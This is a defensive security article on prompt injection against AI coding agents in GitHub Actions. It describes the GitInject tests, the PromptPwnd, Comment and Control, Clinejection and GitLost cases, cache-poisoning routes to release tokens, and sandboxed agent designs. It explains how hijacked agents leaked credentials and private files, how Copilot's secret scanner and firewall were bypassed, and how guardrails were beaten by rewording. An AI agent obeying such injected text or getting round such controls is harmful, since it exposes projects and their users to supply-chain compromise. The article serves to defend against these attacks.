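Nine of the eleven attacks arrive by pull request. Isbarov and colleagues ran these nine under several protective settings, along with five ordinary review tasks to measure how much each setting interferes with normal work.

| Workflow setting | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout step does not store its token | 6 | 5 |
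| Agent has fewer tools | 5 | 4 |
| Workflow deletes Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Cheap combination: token not stored, fewer tools, no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 | 4 |
| Cheap combination plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

Stopping the checkout step from storing its token takes one line in the workflow file and did not prevent any ordinary task. It defeats three thefts because the token is no longer on the disk, but it does not protect the Gemini key, which was never stored there. Removing the agent's command-line tools stopped the tested theft of that key as well, but it also kept the agent from completing the one ordinary task that needed a command line.

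Deleting Markdown files (those ending in .md) removes the malicious configuration file before the agent can load it. This setting could become less effective over time because vendors add new kinds of trusted files with new releases. Google's tool also loads custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's component supports custom tools written as programs. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as attack routes, but a filter limited to Markdown would miss them.

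The combination of defences that loses few tasks still allows the billing attack and one attack that uses the pull request's text to influence the reviewer's judgement. Starting the agent only for trusted authors stops both. The number of lost tasks understates the drawback of this restriction, since an open-source project may have installed the agent specifically to review strangers' contributions.

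In this test, the author filter alone did better than the filter combined with the other settings. Both stopped the same nine attacks, but the filter alone lost one ordinary task instead of two. Every attack in the set came from an untrusted author, though, and the other settings can help when the author is trusted. For example, if a maintainer has already merged a malicious configuration file, the agent will load it even when a trusted author opens the pull request. The filter does nothing then, but deleting the file before the review would help.

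A project can also require a maintainer to approve each outside contribution before any job starts. This stops an attack only if the maintainer withholds approval, because once the run starts, the agent is as easy to mislead as before. Preventing the agent from merging helps only with the last stage. All nine attacks still achieved their immediate goal, although a misleading approval could no longer get a change merged without a person.

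### Why simulated tests missed most of the real successes

Earlier benchmarks of prompt injection mostly give the model simulated tools and record what it tries to do. This takes fewer resources than running real pipelines, but it can undercount credential theft. When a hijacked model looks for the token that the checkout step would have stored, the simulated command line returns nothing, because no checkout took place. The benchmark then records a failed attack, even though the same action on a real runner would return a working token.

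Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs on 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which succeeded live. AgentDojo, the best of the three simulators, missed 10 of the 14 (71 per cent) and predicted eight successes that did not happen. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. A simulator can, for instance, show a model reading a variable that the real runner hides or contacting an outside server that the real runner blocks.

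The overall accuracy figures are misleading. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the real outcome in 80 per cent of cases, and AgentDojo in 74 per cent. But InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, which was correct for 55 of the 69 combinations, so they missed every attack that succeeded.

The miss rates do not generalize to all simulators, because six of the ten attack tasks in the comparison depend on files or processes that exist only on a real runner, and none of the three benchmarks was built to imitate one. A simulator that included those files and processes would miss fewer attacks. Still, a maintainer who wants to know whether an agent can leak a token needs a test environment that contains one.

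Live runs also showed that one proposed attack did not work for outsiders. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed it for a workflow in which an agent repairs failing builds. A contributor adds a test whose error message contains instructions, and the agent reads them in the log. When the researchers tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for. Only that omission blocked outsiders, and anyone with permission to push code to the project could still use the attack, including someone who had stolen a maintainer's account.

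### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

Two earlier disclosures had shown the same kind of theft without measuring how often it works. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes how researchers at Aikido hijacked the agent that sorted issues in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, working in a private copy with test credentials. The agent's job had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a job token that could change issues and pull requests. An issue with hidden instructions made the agent publish credentials in the text of that issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido also found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies.

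By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's components do not run for people without write access to the repository, but a project can turn this protection off. Daelman calls Anthropic's setting for turning it off extremely dangerous and reports that an attacker who can start such a workflow can almost always obtain a privileged token. In GitInject, Isbarov and colleagues tested an Anthropic issue workflow with the protection off and no restriction on the agent's tools, and their attempt to steal the token failed in every run with three Claude models. The two findings are compatible because GitInject's result covers one specific attack, and an attacker who fails can try a different one.

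In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published a set of attacks called Comment and Control, some of which he developed with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attacks worked on Anthropic's security review component, Google's Gemini component and GitHub's Copilot agent. All three agents leaked credentials through GitHub, in a comment, a log or a proposed code change, so the attacker needed no outside server. The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically. Somebody had to assign the issue to Copilot, but the injected instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

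Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), explains how he got past all three of Copilot's protections outside the model. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the agent's command line but left them in neighbouring processes, which the agent could inspect. A scanner checked outgoing code for tokens but did not recognise them in another text encoding. A firewall limited network connections, but the agent needed access to GitHub to deliver its work, and the tokens left by that route.

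The vendors accepted the findings and mostly made narrow fixes. Anthropic rated its case 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 and blocked the command he had used to list running processes. ThreatCluster quotes the company as saying the component "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that an agent can get the same information in other ways, though he did not attempt a complete attack after the fix. Google paid $1,337 and, according to SecurityWeek, added warnings to the model's instructions but left its tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue. It reopened the report after Guan showed that GitHub's own code included measures to prevent the leak, then paid $500 and called the problem an architectural limitation.

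Guan recommends listing the few tools and secrets an agent needs and denying the rest, since a list of forbidden commands will always be incomplete. GitHub's description of the problem as architectural also supports this approach. As long as the agent and the secrets share a machine, each fix closes only one path between them.

### What a low success rate justifies

Newer models are much harder to hijack than most of those in GitInject. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on a general test of injected instructions. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6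 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Cheaper models, which projects may prefer for routine work such as sorting issues, are also improving. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress with Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Anthropic has since released two more models, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these results do not cover its newest products.

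Figures for coding agents are scarcer. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, cites Anthropic's system card for attack success rates of 0.41 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. The tests used attacks that adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts at each scenario. VentureBeat had reported a rate of zero for the older Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, also over 200 attempts. Either the attacks had become stronger by the time Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, or Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.6. Either way, a maintainer who expected the zero rate to hold for the later model would have been wrong.

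Success rates also depend on the environment. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1 per cent.

A rough estimate of the effect of retries treats attempts as independent, each with the same probability p of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.2 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 18 per cent.

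Real attempts are not independent, and measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. A likely reason is that some situations are much harder to exploit than others, so repetition helps a lot in some and hardly at all in the rest. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than one who repeats the same few attacks.

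Attackers can also spread their attempts over many projects. At a 0.2 per cent success rate, one attempt on each of 10,000 vulnerable projects would produce about 20 successes, and no maintainer would see more than one suspicious pull request. Attempts on this scale are plausible, since the wfx-loot campaign probed more than 60,000 repositories.

Failed attempts on a single project may not be visible either. An attacker can read a public repository's workflow files and often reconstruct what the agent will receive. GitInject includes a mode that uses this reconstruction to refine an attack directly against the model, in less than five seconds per try, before running anything on GitHub. An attacker could do the same on a private account, so the target would see only the version that worked.

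A low injection success rate is a good reason to choose one model over another, and it can justify letting an agent read strangers' text where a successful injection would result in only a wrong label or a misleading comment. It does not justify putting a publishing token in the same job, because the attacker can choose the project, the moment and the number of attempts, and needs to succeed only once to release a malicious version to everyone who installs the package.

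## How an attack moves from a low-privilege job to a release job

An attacker can steal a project's publishing tokens through an agent's job even if the tokens are kept out of that job. The project behind Cline, an open-source coding agent, kept its tokens in separate release workflows when it added an agent to sort incoming issues. The issue-sorting job could not publish anything, but it could save files to a cache that the nightly release jobs restored. An attacker could use that cache to reach the tokens.

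### The triage agent's job

Cline's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's GitHub component whenever somebody opened an issue. The maintainers had turned off the component's protection against people without write access, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that the agent could run shell commands, edit files and search the web.

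The job contained little worth stealing. *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), describes a job token that could read the repository and write to issues but not push code. The only stored secret was the model API key. The triage job in the invented example has the same two credentials.

The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's instructions. Khan found that a title written to look like an error message could get the agent to install a package. The package's address named Cline's repository but could lead to a commit in a stranger's fork, because GitHub lets people refer to a fork's commits as if they belonged to the original repository. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) traces this trick to 2023 research by the company Chainguard. npm, the JavaScript package manager, runs a package's install script straight away, so the agent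 had no chance to inspect the code first.

npm has since become stricter. According to GitHub, which owns npm, version 12 blocks install scripts and dependencies fetched from Git addresses by default. This closes the particular route Khan used, but an agent that obeys strangers and has a shell can run other commands.

### From the triage job to the nightly release

A cache stores a folder under a name called a key, and a later job can use the same key to retrieve the folder. Cline's nightly workflow built its key from the runner's operating system and a hash of the file that lists the project's exact dependencies. The file was public, so an outsider could calculate the key.

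At the time, any job that ran on the default branch could save files to the cache under any key, even if its workflow never used caching. Willison (2026) writes in a short summary that both of Cline's workflows used the same key, but Khan and Rizwan agree that the attack didn't require this. A maintainer who searched the workflow files for matching keys could therefore have missed the connection between the workflows.

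GitHub doesn't let a job change an existing cache entry, and the triage job's token had no permission to delete one. But GitHub itself deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds its limit, which is 10 GB by default. An attacker could therefore save more than 10 GB of junk to make GitHub delete the genuine dependencies, then save malicious files under the same key.

Khan and Rizwan say that GitHub removes cache entries as soon as a repository passes its cache limit. But GitHub announced in *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) that it would check every hour from November 2025, rather than every 24 hours. Even an hourly check would be fast enough for the attack, because a job on GitHub's machines can run for several hours. Khan considers the old daily check a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who could not delete entries.

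Buying more cache space does not solve the problem. GitHub (2025) now sells space beyond the 10 GB, and an attacker needs more junk data to fill a larger cache. But Cline's cache key changed whenever its dependencies did, and a new key has no entry yet. An attacker who saw an updated dependency list in a pull request could calculate the next key and save malicious files under it before a genuine job used it.

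The nightly workflow restored a folder of installed dependencies and then ran npm's clean-install command, which deletes that folder and rebuilds it, so malicious dependencies in the folder would not have survived. But restoring a cache can also change files elsewhere on the runner. A tool that Khan had published to demonstrate cache poisoning alters the runner's copy of the standard checkout step. That step's clean-up code runs at the end of the job, when the runner still has the job's secrets in memory. The map of a pipeline therefore needs an arrow to every job that restores a cache the attacker can write to, even if the job seems to discard the restored files.

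### Why nightly tokens could publish production releases

Cline's two nightly workflows held three publishing tokens between them, one each for the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, OpenVSX (an alternative registry of editor extensions) and npm. The production release workflow did not restore the cache, and Cline later told Khan that production releases also needed a maintainer's approval. Neither measure protected production releases, because the nightly tokens could publish them too.

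The Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension. Cline published its nightly and production extensions as the same publisher, so a token for one worked for both. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool under the same package name.

The approval rule applied only to a GitHub workflow, so someone with a nightly token could bypass it by uploading a production version directly to the registry, as the attacker did with LiteLLM in March. By Cline's count, its extension had five million installs, and editors can update extensions automatically.

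Khan recommends publishing nightly versions under a separate publisher and package name, with tokens that work only there. An attacker who steals a nightly token can then harm only the people who test nightly versions. However, the project has to maintain two listings, and testers have to switch to the new one.

### What is known about the theft

Khan demonstrated only the first part of the attack. He tested it in a copy of Cline's repository with his own API key, and his issue title got Claude to install the package in every attempt. He did not poison Cline's real cache, though he had used the cache technique successfully in reports to other projects. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a later statement from him stressing that he tested on the copy.

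Cline confirmed that the triage and nightly workflows shared a cache, that an attacker could have moved from one to the other, and that someone had obtained publishing credentials. But Rizwan describes the route through the cache only as possible, and gives no log or other record of the theft.

The thief's identity and method remain uncertain. Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs had failed at the checkout step's clean-up without printing anything. Khan recognised this as the trace his tool leaves when the altered step malfunctions. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him and claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials. A week later, someone published an unauthorised version of the command-line tool using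 an npm token that Cline had failed to revoke.

Cache poisoning is the most likely explanation, but the failed runs prove only that some attempts went wrong, and a successful one could have looked like a normal run. Khan also says it is unclear whether the attempts began with the triage agent, and another hijacked job on the default branch could have written to the same cache. SafeDep notes in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. The evidence that Cline's agent opened a route to the tokens is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the thief used that route.

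### Caches under the current rules

The evidence for cache poisoning is stronger in the attack on Ultralytics in December 2024. Houwing reports that a workflow inserted a pull request's branch name into a shell command, which let the attackers run code and poison the project's cache. Ultralytics' own release workflow then restored the cache, and built and published two releases containing a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. The attackers needed no publishing token for these releases. They uploaded two more with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

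GitHub restricted this route in June 2026. A job can no longer write to the default branch's cache if an outsider could have triggered it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). GitHub's *cache action usage* documentation lists seven events that still allow writing, including a push, a schedule and a manual start, but not the opening of an issue. Cline's triage job would now be able to restore the shared cache but not poison it.

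The rule depends on the event that starts the job, whatever text the job reads. An agent that runs every night and reads the day's issues can write to the cache, because a schedule counts as a trusted event. So can an agent that a maintainer starts by hand to look at a stranger's issue. Cline's workflow may have allowed a manual start too, since its instructions had a place for an issue number given as an input. A test job that runs after each merge can also write to the cache, and so can any malicious dependency it installs.

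GitHub also limits cache sharing between branches. Only reruns of the same pull request can restore a cache saved by a pull_request job. But a job on another branch or a version tag can restore entries from the default branch, so one poisoned entry there can reach a release workflow that starts from a tag. GitHub does not sign or verify cache contents.

For the cases that the June rule leaves open, maintainers can restrict cache access themselves. In *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, Gooding (2026) reported in September that a new setting, cache-mode, limits a workflow's access to the cache. GitHub says the setting also works for single jobs, so it suits a scheduled agent. On Buildkite, another pipeline service, all jobs in a cluster share cache entries by default, but administrators can set a central policy that prevents fork pull requests from writing to the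 caches that release builds use.

Making the agent's cache access read-only has little downside if a trusted workflow, such as one that runs after each push, keeps the cache filled. Without such a workflow, the agent's job has to download its dependencies on every run. GitHub only prints a warning when it blocks a cache save, so a maintainer may notice slower runs before finding the cause.

A job with publishing credentials is safest if it restores no cache. Cline removed caching from all its publishing workflows after the incident. A fresh installation takes a few minutes longer, by Khan's estimate, and the release will fail if the package registry is unavailable then.

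In the invented example, the triage job can write to the cache that the other three jobs restore. The table shows which credentials a hijacked triage agent can reach as the maintainers remove the cache from each job in turn, assuming the jobs have no other connection.

| Jobs that still restore the cache | Credentials within reach | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Test, nightly, release | 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 | 7 |
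| Test, nightly | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| Test | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 2 |

Cline's layout resembled the second row, with a production workflow that avoided the cache and nightly workflows that used it. In the example, removing the cache from the release job protects that job's signing identity and deployment role. But if the nightly token can publish ordinary releases, the attacker can still use it to reach every user who updates. The maintainers need the third row's layout to keep all the publishing credentials out of the attacker's reach.

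If the triage job starts when someone opens an issue, GitHub's June rule already reduces the total to two in every row. If the job runs on a schedule, the totals in the table still apply until the maintainers make its cache access read-only.

### Build artifacts

An artifact is often harder to remove than a cache, because the release job may need the file. If it does, a hijacked test job can alter the program that the release job signs, or a script that runs where the release credentials are available.

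To close this channel, a project can build the release again from the reviewed commit, in a clean job that takes no files from the agent or test jobs. The project then has to build the program twice, and users receive a different copy from the one it tested. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file, the project can compare the two copies. Many builds are not reproducible because they include details such as the time of the build.

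If the same job makes a file and calculates its checksum, the checksum can't show whether that job tampered with the file. A hijacked job can alter the file first and then report a correct checksum for the altered version.

Some artifacts are only data, such as a test report that a later job attaches to a pull request. The later job can accept these if it executes nothing from them and unpacks them into an empty folder, where they cannot replace a script. These precautions matter especially with workflow_run, a trigger that starts a workflow when another one finishes. Projects use it to test a stranger's pull request without secrets and then post the result from a second workflow with more permissions. If the second workflow runs a file from the first, the stranger's code gets those permissions.

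Credentials can also leave a job inside an artifact. Houwing mentions that Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found tokens in the build artifacts of projects owned by Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. A job that uploads its whole working folder may also upload the token that the checkout step saved there. Uploading only named files prevents this, but somebody has to update the list when the build changes.

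### Job outputs used in scripts

A job can pass short text values, called outputs, to later jobs in the same workflow. A triage agent might output a label, and an agent that prepares releases might output a version number. This is dangerous when the workflow pastes an output into a shell script. GitHub inserts the text before the shell reads the script, so the shell treats the value as part of the script and can run commands contained in it. The Ultralytics attack used a branch name to run commands this way, and an attacker who hijacks an agent can do the same with its output.

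The script can instead receive the value through an environment variable and quote it, so the shell treats it as text. The receiving job should also check the value against a list of allowed labels or the expected form of a version number. These measures take a few lines per value, and the agent can then return only answers the maintainers anticipated.

A value can pass such a check and still cause harm. If an agent chooses which commit to release, an attacker who hijacks it can make it supply a valid identifier for the attacker's code in a fork. The release job should therefore take the commit from the protected branch or the event that started the workflow, not from the agent.

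Some outputs, such as a summary for another agent, have to be free text. Quoting the text can keep a shell from executing it, but a language model may still follow instructions in it, so the second agent's job needs to be as free of valuable credentials as the first agent's.

### Repository files and workflow definitions

A slower attack uses a job token with permission to write code. The hijacked job changes a build script in the repository, and the release job runs the new version days later. GitHub does not let the job token change workflow files, but this gives limited protection because many workflows call scripts stored elsewhere in the repository. A stolen personal access token may also be able to change workflow files, as the one stolen in the October attack on LiteLLM could.

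Giving the agent's job a token that can only read code closes the direct route. Maintainers of older projects should check this setting, because GitHub originally gave every workflow a token with broad write access. Houwing notes that GitHub made the default token read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories.

An agent that repairs code cannot push its changes with a read-only token. A common compromise is to let the agent write to its own branch and have a person review the change before merging it. The project then needs a rule that protects the default branch, because permission to write code otherwise covers that branch too. The project must also prevent the agent from approving its own changes. GitHub workflows could at first approve pull requests and so satisfy a rule that required an approval. In 2022, GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but left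 workflow approvals allowed by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

Build scripts, workflow files and release tags deserve the strictest protection, because a release job may act on all of them. Houwing's *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action* (2026) recommends reviewing workflows, preventing changes to published releases, and using GitHub rulesets, which control changes to branches and tags. These measures slow urgent fixes, and a project with one maintainer has no second person to review changes. They also fail if an attacker steals a token that can change the rules.

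The Trivy attack showed that a release workflow should also pin the components it loads from other repositories, but pinned components do not receive fixes automatically. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* gives a recent example. When GitHub changed its checkout step to reject code from forks under risky triggers, workflows that followed a supported major version got the change at once, but projects that had pinned the step had to update it themselves.

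### The right to start other workflows

A job token can start other workflows through workflow_dispatch, which requires permission to manage workflow runs, or repository_dispatch, which requires permission to write code. With workflow_dispatch, a hijacked job can start any workflow that accepts this event and choose its inputs. If the release workflow uses an input to decide which version to publish, or pastes one into a script, the attacker can influence a job that has publishing credentials.

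These permissions also weaken the new cache rule. A job that starts from an issue cannot write to the default branch's cache, but a workflow it starts through workflow_dispatch can, because GitHub counts this event as trusted. If the second workflow runs an agent or a script on text from the first, the attacker may get write access to the cache. A job with permission to manage workflow runs can also delete cache entries, so the attacker wouldn't need to fill the cache with junk first.

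Most agents can do without either permission. A triage agent doesn't need to start workflows. An agent that repairs failing tests may have reason to rerun them, but a maintainer can start the rerun instead, or the project can write a small separate workflow that reruns tests and accepts no free text.

GitHub has also added execution protections, which let administrators decide who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. These became generally available in 2026 for single repositories as well as organisations. Because a strict policy can block legitimate automation that people have forgotten about, GitHub (2026) described an evaluation mode in its March roadmap that lists the runs a policy would have stopped but lets them continue.

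Such a policy can keep a hijacked agent from starting a release, but the agent may be able to wait for one. Cline's nightly workflow ran on a schedule, so an attacker who had poisoned the cache did not need permission to start it.

### Runners that stay in use

An attack can also move between jobs without using any of the platform features described above if an organisation keeps a self-hosted runner between jobs. A hijacked job can replace a compiler on the runner, change a shell's start-up file or leave a background program waiting for a release job's publishing token. The two jobs may look unconnected in the workflow files, so the map needs to include which machines each job can use.

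The reliable remedy is to create a new virtual machine for every job and destroy it afterwards, because an attacker can leave files outside the project folder that remain after the folder is deleted. The organisation then has to maintain a clean machine image, wait for each machine to start, and download tools that a permanent machine would already have. If the machines share a disk to save time, a job can leave malicious files on it for the next one.

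A cheaper option is to reserve some machines for release jobs and run agents and tests on others, which keeps an agent from leaving anything on a release machine directly. But jobs within each group can still affect one another. If the nightly and release jobs share a machine, a malicious dependency in the nightly job can stay on the machine and steal the release credentials when the release job runs. If someone can edit a workflow file to send a test job to the release machines, the project also has to restrict which repositories and workflows can use those machines.

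## Running the agent without secrets

With every path between jobs closed, the triage agent in the invented example still has two credentials of its own, a model API key and a job token. Reaching the model requires the key, and reading the repository requires the token. The agent needs only the answers to these requests, so another program can hold the credentials, make the requests and pass the answers back.

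GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in GitHub Actions, works this way. A maintainer describes the agent's task in ordinary language in a Markdown file and lists settings at the top, such as permissions and allowed websites. A compiler turns the file into a normal Actions workflow. GitHub designed the product assuming that an agent will try to read what it shouldn't and misuse every channel it has.

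### How the agent reads without a credential

Suppose a stranger reports that the program crashes on start-up, and the triage agent must check whether anyone has reported this before. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the product's technical documentation, two short jobs run first. One checks whether the person who triggered the workflow is allowed to, and the other cleans the text of the issue, for example by removing control characters and links to unapproved sites. The agent's job then fetches the repository, sets up the programming tools and starts the agent in a container, a group of processes with its own restricted view of the machine's files and network.

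The agent begins by asking the model what to do. Its container has no model key, so it sends the request to an API proxy, a small program in a second container. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the model provider. If an injected instruction makes the agent search its environment variables and running processes for the key, the agent will not find it.

To look up earlier reports, the agent calls a tool that reads issues through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A gateway in another container starts these servers, and no other component has their credentials. The GitHub server uses its token to fetch the issue and returns only the text to the agent. Maintainers choose which tools the server offers, so they can allow code search and leave out any tool that changes a branch.

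On public repositories, the gateway by default removes content written by anyone other than the project's owners, members and collaborators. This keeps most injected instructions in older issues and comments from reaching the agent. The filter doesn't help a triage agent much, because its job is to read issues from strangers, and GitHub tells maintainers to turn the filter off for such workflows.

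The agent's remaining traffic goes through a firewall. The container is on a private network whose only exit is a web proxy that allows connections only to listed domains. A triage agent needs few domains. An agent that installs Python packages also needs the package index.

Files are harder to restrict, because a coding agent needs the compilers and other tools that earlier steps installed. GitHub therefore mounts the machine's file system read-only in the container and covers selected paths with empty folders. The agent can run an installed compiler but can't alter it or see the files in the covered paths.

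According to the technical documentation, the home directory and the folder for temporary files are writable in this mode, an exception that GitHub's blog post leaves out. Command-line tools often save logins in the home directory, so maintainers should avoid logging in to anything in this job before the agent starts. The agent can also leave files there, which is a risk if a later step on the same machine runs or trusts them.

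GitHub's descriptions also differ on whether the agent has any token. The blog post states a goal of zero access to secrets. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) forbids only write access and allows the agent's process a read-only token. Maintainers can check their own workflow in the compiled file, which shows each job's permissions and where each secret goes.

### How a proposal becomes a change

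The agent classifies the crash report as a duplicate, which calls for a label and a comment linking to the older issue. It has no credential to add either, so it can only request them through a tool that checks the form of each request and writes it to a file. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs.

When the agent exits, its job searches the output files for known secret values, blanks any it finds and uploads the files as an artifact. Like GitHub's log filter, the search would miss a secret in another text encoding. It is a backup, since the job shouldn't contain secrets anyway.

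A separate job on another machine downloads the artifact. This job can write to issues, but first it puts every request through a fixed series of checks. It rejects any type of change the maintainers haven't allowed and limits the number of changes. For the types the maintainers have enabled, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows one comment, one new issue, one pull request and five label requests per run by default. The job then cleans the text, including by removing links to unapproved domains. It also controls where each change goes. The agent can choose an issue other than the one that triggered it only if the maintainers have allowed any target.

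These checks are ordinary code, so an attacker can't get around them with persuasive text. Most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement instead, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a review of 142 studies of AI-assisted programming. The review lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the open research problems.

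GitHub's design includes one check of the weaker kind. Between the agent's job and the write job, another model can review the proposed changes, and a negative verdict stops all of them. Maintainers can add conventional scanners to this stage. The text that misled the agent may also mislead this model, but the model has no write permission, and the proposal still goes through the fixed checks.

The order of these stages protects the write credential. GitHub creates a job token when a job starts, so the token that can change issues doesn't exist until the agent has exited, and it is then on a different machine. Even an agent that had broken out of its container could not find it. The agent also can't alter a request after it has passed the checks, or reword one after the write job has rejected it. Because the write job receives the finished list of requests, it can enforce a limit on the whole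 run.

The disadvantage is that the agent never receives the results of its changes. It can't open a pull request, wait for the project's tests and correct the code in the same run. It also has no number for an issue it has just proposed, so it uses a temporary name that the write job later replaces.

A project can use the same arrangement for other services. GitHub's write job can create entries in Jira and Linear, two commercial issue trackers, with keys that the agent's job never receives.

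The checks on the agent's output do not cover its cache. In GitHub's published order of steps, the agent's job saves its cache before the second model examines anything, and the write job checks only the proposed changes. A hijacked agent could therefore poison a cache that other jobs restore, if the event that started the run allows cache writes. GitHub advises against sharing writable caches between untrusted runs and runs on protected branches.

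### The last two credentials

Moving the triage agent's model key and job token out of its container leaves the agent no credentials to read. The invented project now has eight credentials instead of seven, because the write job gets its own job token.

| Credential | Where it is | What a hijacked triage agent can still do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Proxy | Send requests to the model at the project's expense |
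| Job token with read access | Gateway | Read whatever the token and the permitted tools allow |
| Job token with write access to issues | Write job | Propose labels and comments within the limits |

The inventory therefore needs separate entries for credentials an attacker can read and those an attacker can only use through another program. A stolen key keeps working until the project revokes it. Misuse through the proxy or gateway stops when the job ends, and it leaves records because GitHub logs traffic at the firewall, the proxy and the gateway.

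The agent has zero secrets only if its container isolation holds. The model key and the read-only token are still on the same machine, so a container escape could expose both. That risk may be acceptable for these two credentials, but accepting it here doesn't justify adding a publishing token to the job behind another proxy, because a separate job keeps that token off the machine entirely.

### Spending a key the agent cannot see

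The proxy adds the model key to whatever the agent sends, so a hijacked agent can use the model for an attacker's purposes or run up the bill. A malicious package that the agent installs in its container can do the same. GitHub warns maintainers not to rely on the proxy to keep other code in the container from using the model.

GitHub lets maintainers limit the number of turns Claude takes in a run, but this limit doesn't restrict a program that calls the proxy directly, because the program takes no turns. A spending limit set with the model provider is more reliable, and a time limit on the job also helps. The small bills in the GitInject tests don't show how much an attack could cost, because those runs did not include a program built to make as many requests as possible.

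### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack on Agentic Workflows that stole no credential. Levi showed in *GitLost* that an outsider could get data from an organisation's private repositories by opening an issue in one of its public ones. The workflow started when somebody assigned the issue, read the issue's title and text, and replied with a comment. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories.

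SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that researchers wrote an issue that looked like a plausible request from sales leadership. The agent fetched README files from public and private repositories and published their contents in a comment. GitHub's guardrails blocked some versions, so the researchers varied the wording until one got through.

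The agent did not need to see a token. MCP Directory's *GitLost* identifies an MCP server as the component that leaked the data, so the private files came back through the same kind of tool call as any legitimate read. The workflow then posted a comment, which it was allowed to do. Checks on the number and type of outputs could not have helped, and a search for secrets or forbidden links might find nothing in a README.

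The firewall did not stop GitLost either. GitHub Next's *security architecture*, written by GitHub's research group before the attack, describes three network traffic controls and claims that an attacker must defeat all three to get data out. In GitLost, the data left in a comment, which GitHub's own write process delivers.

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) repeats Noma's claim that the attacker only had to open an issue and wait, which makes the weakness sound more general than it was. An ordinary job token doesn't give access to an organisation's other private repositories, and GitHub's instructions for reading them require a personal access token with broader rights. Somebody must have supplied that access, and a person or an automatic rule also had to assign the issue.

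The most dependable fix is a token that can read only the repository the agent works on. GitHub also has a setting that restricts the agent to listed repositories, but if maintainers leave it out, the agent can read everything the token can. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* notes that the filter can narrow a token's access but never widen it. If an agent has to compare code across private repositories, it should publish its results somewhere private too.

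### Choosing which outputs to allow

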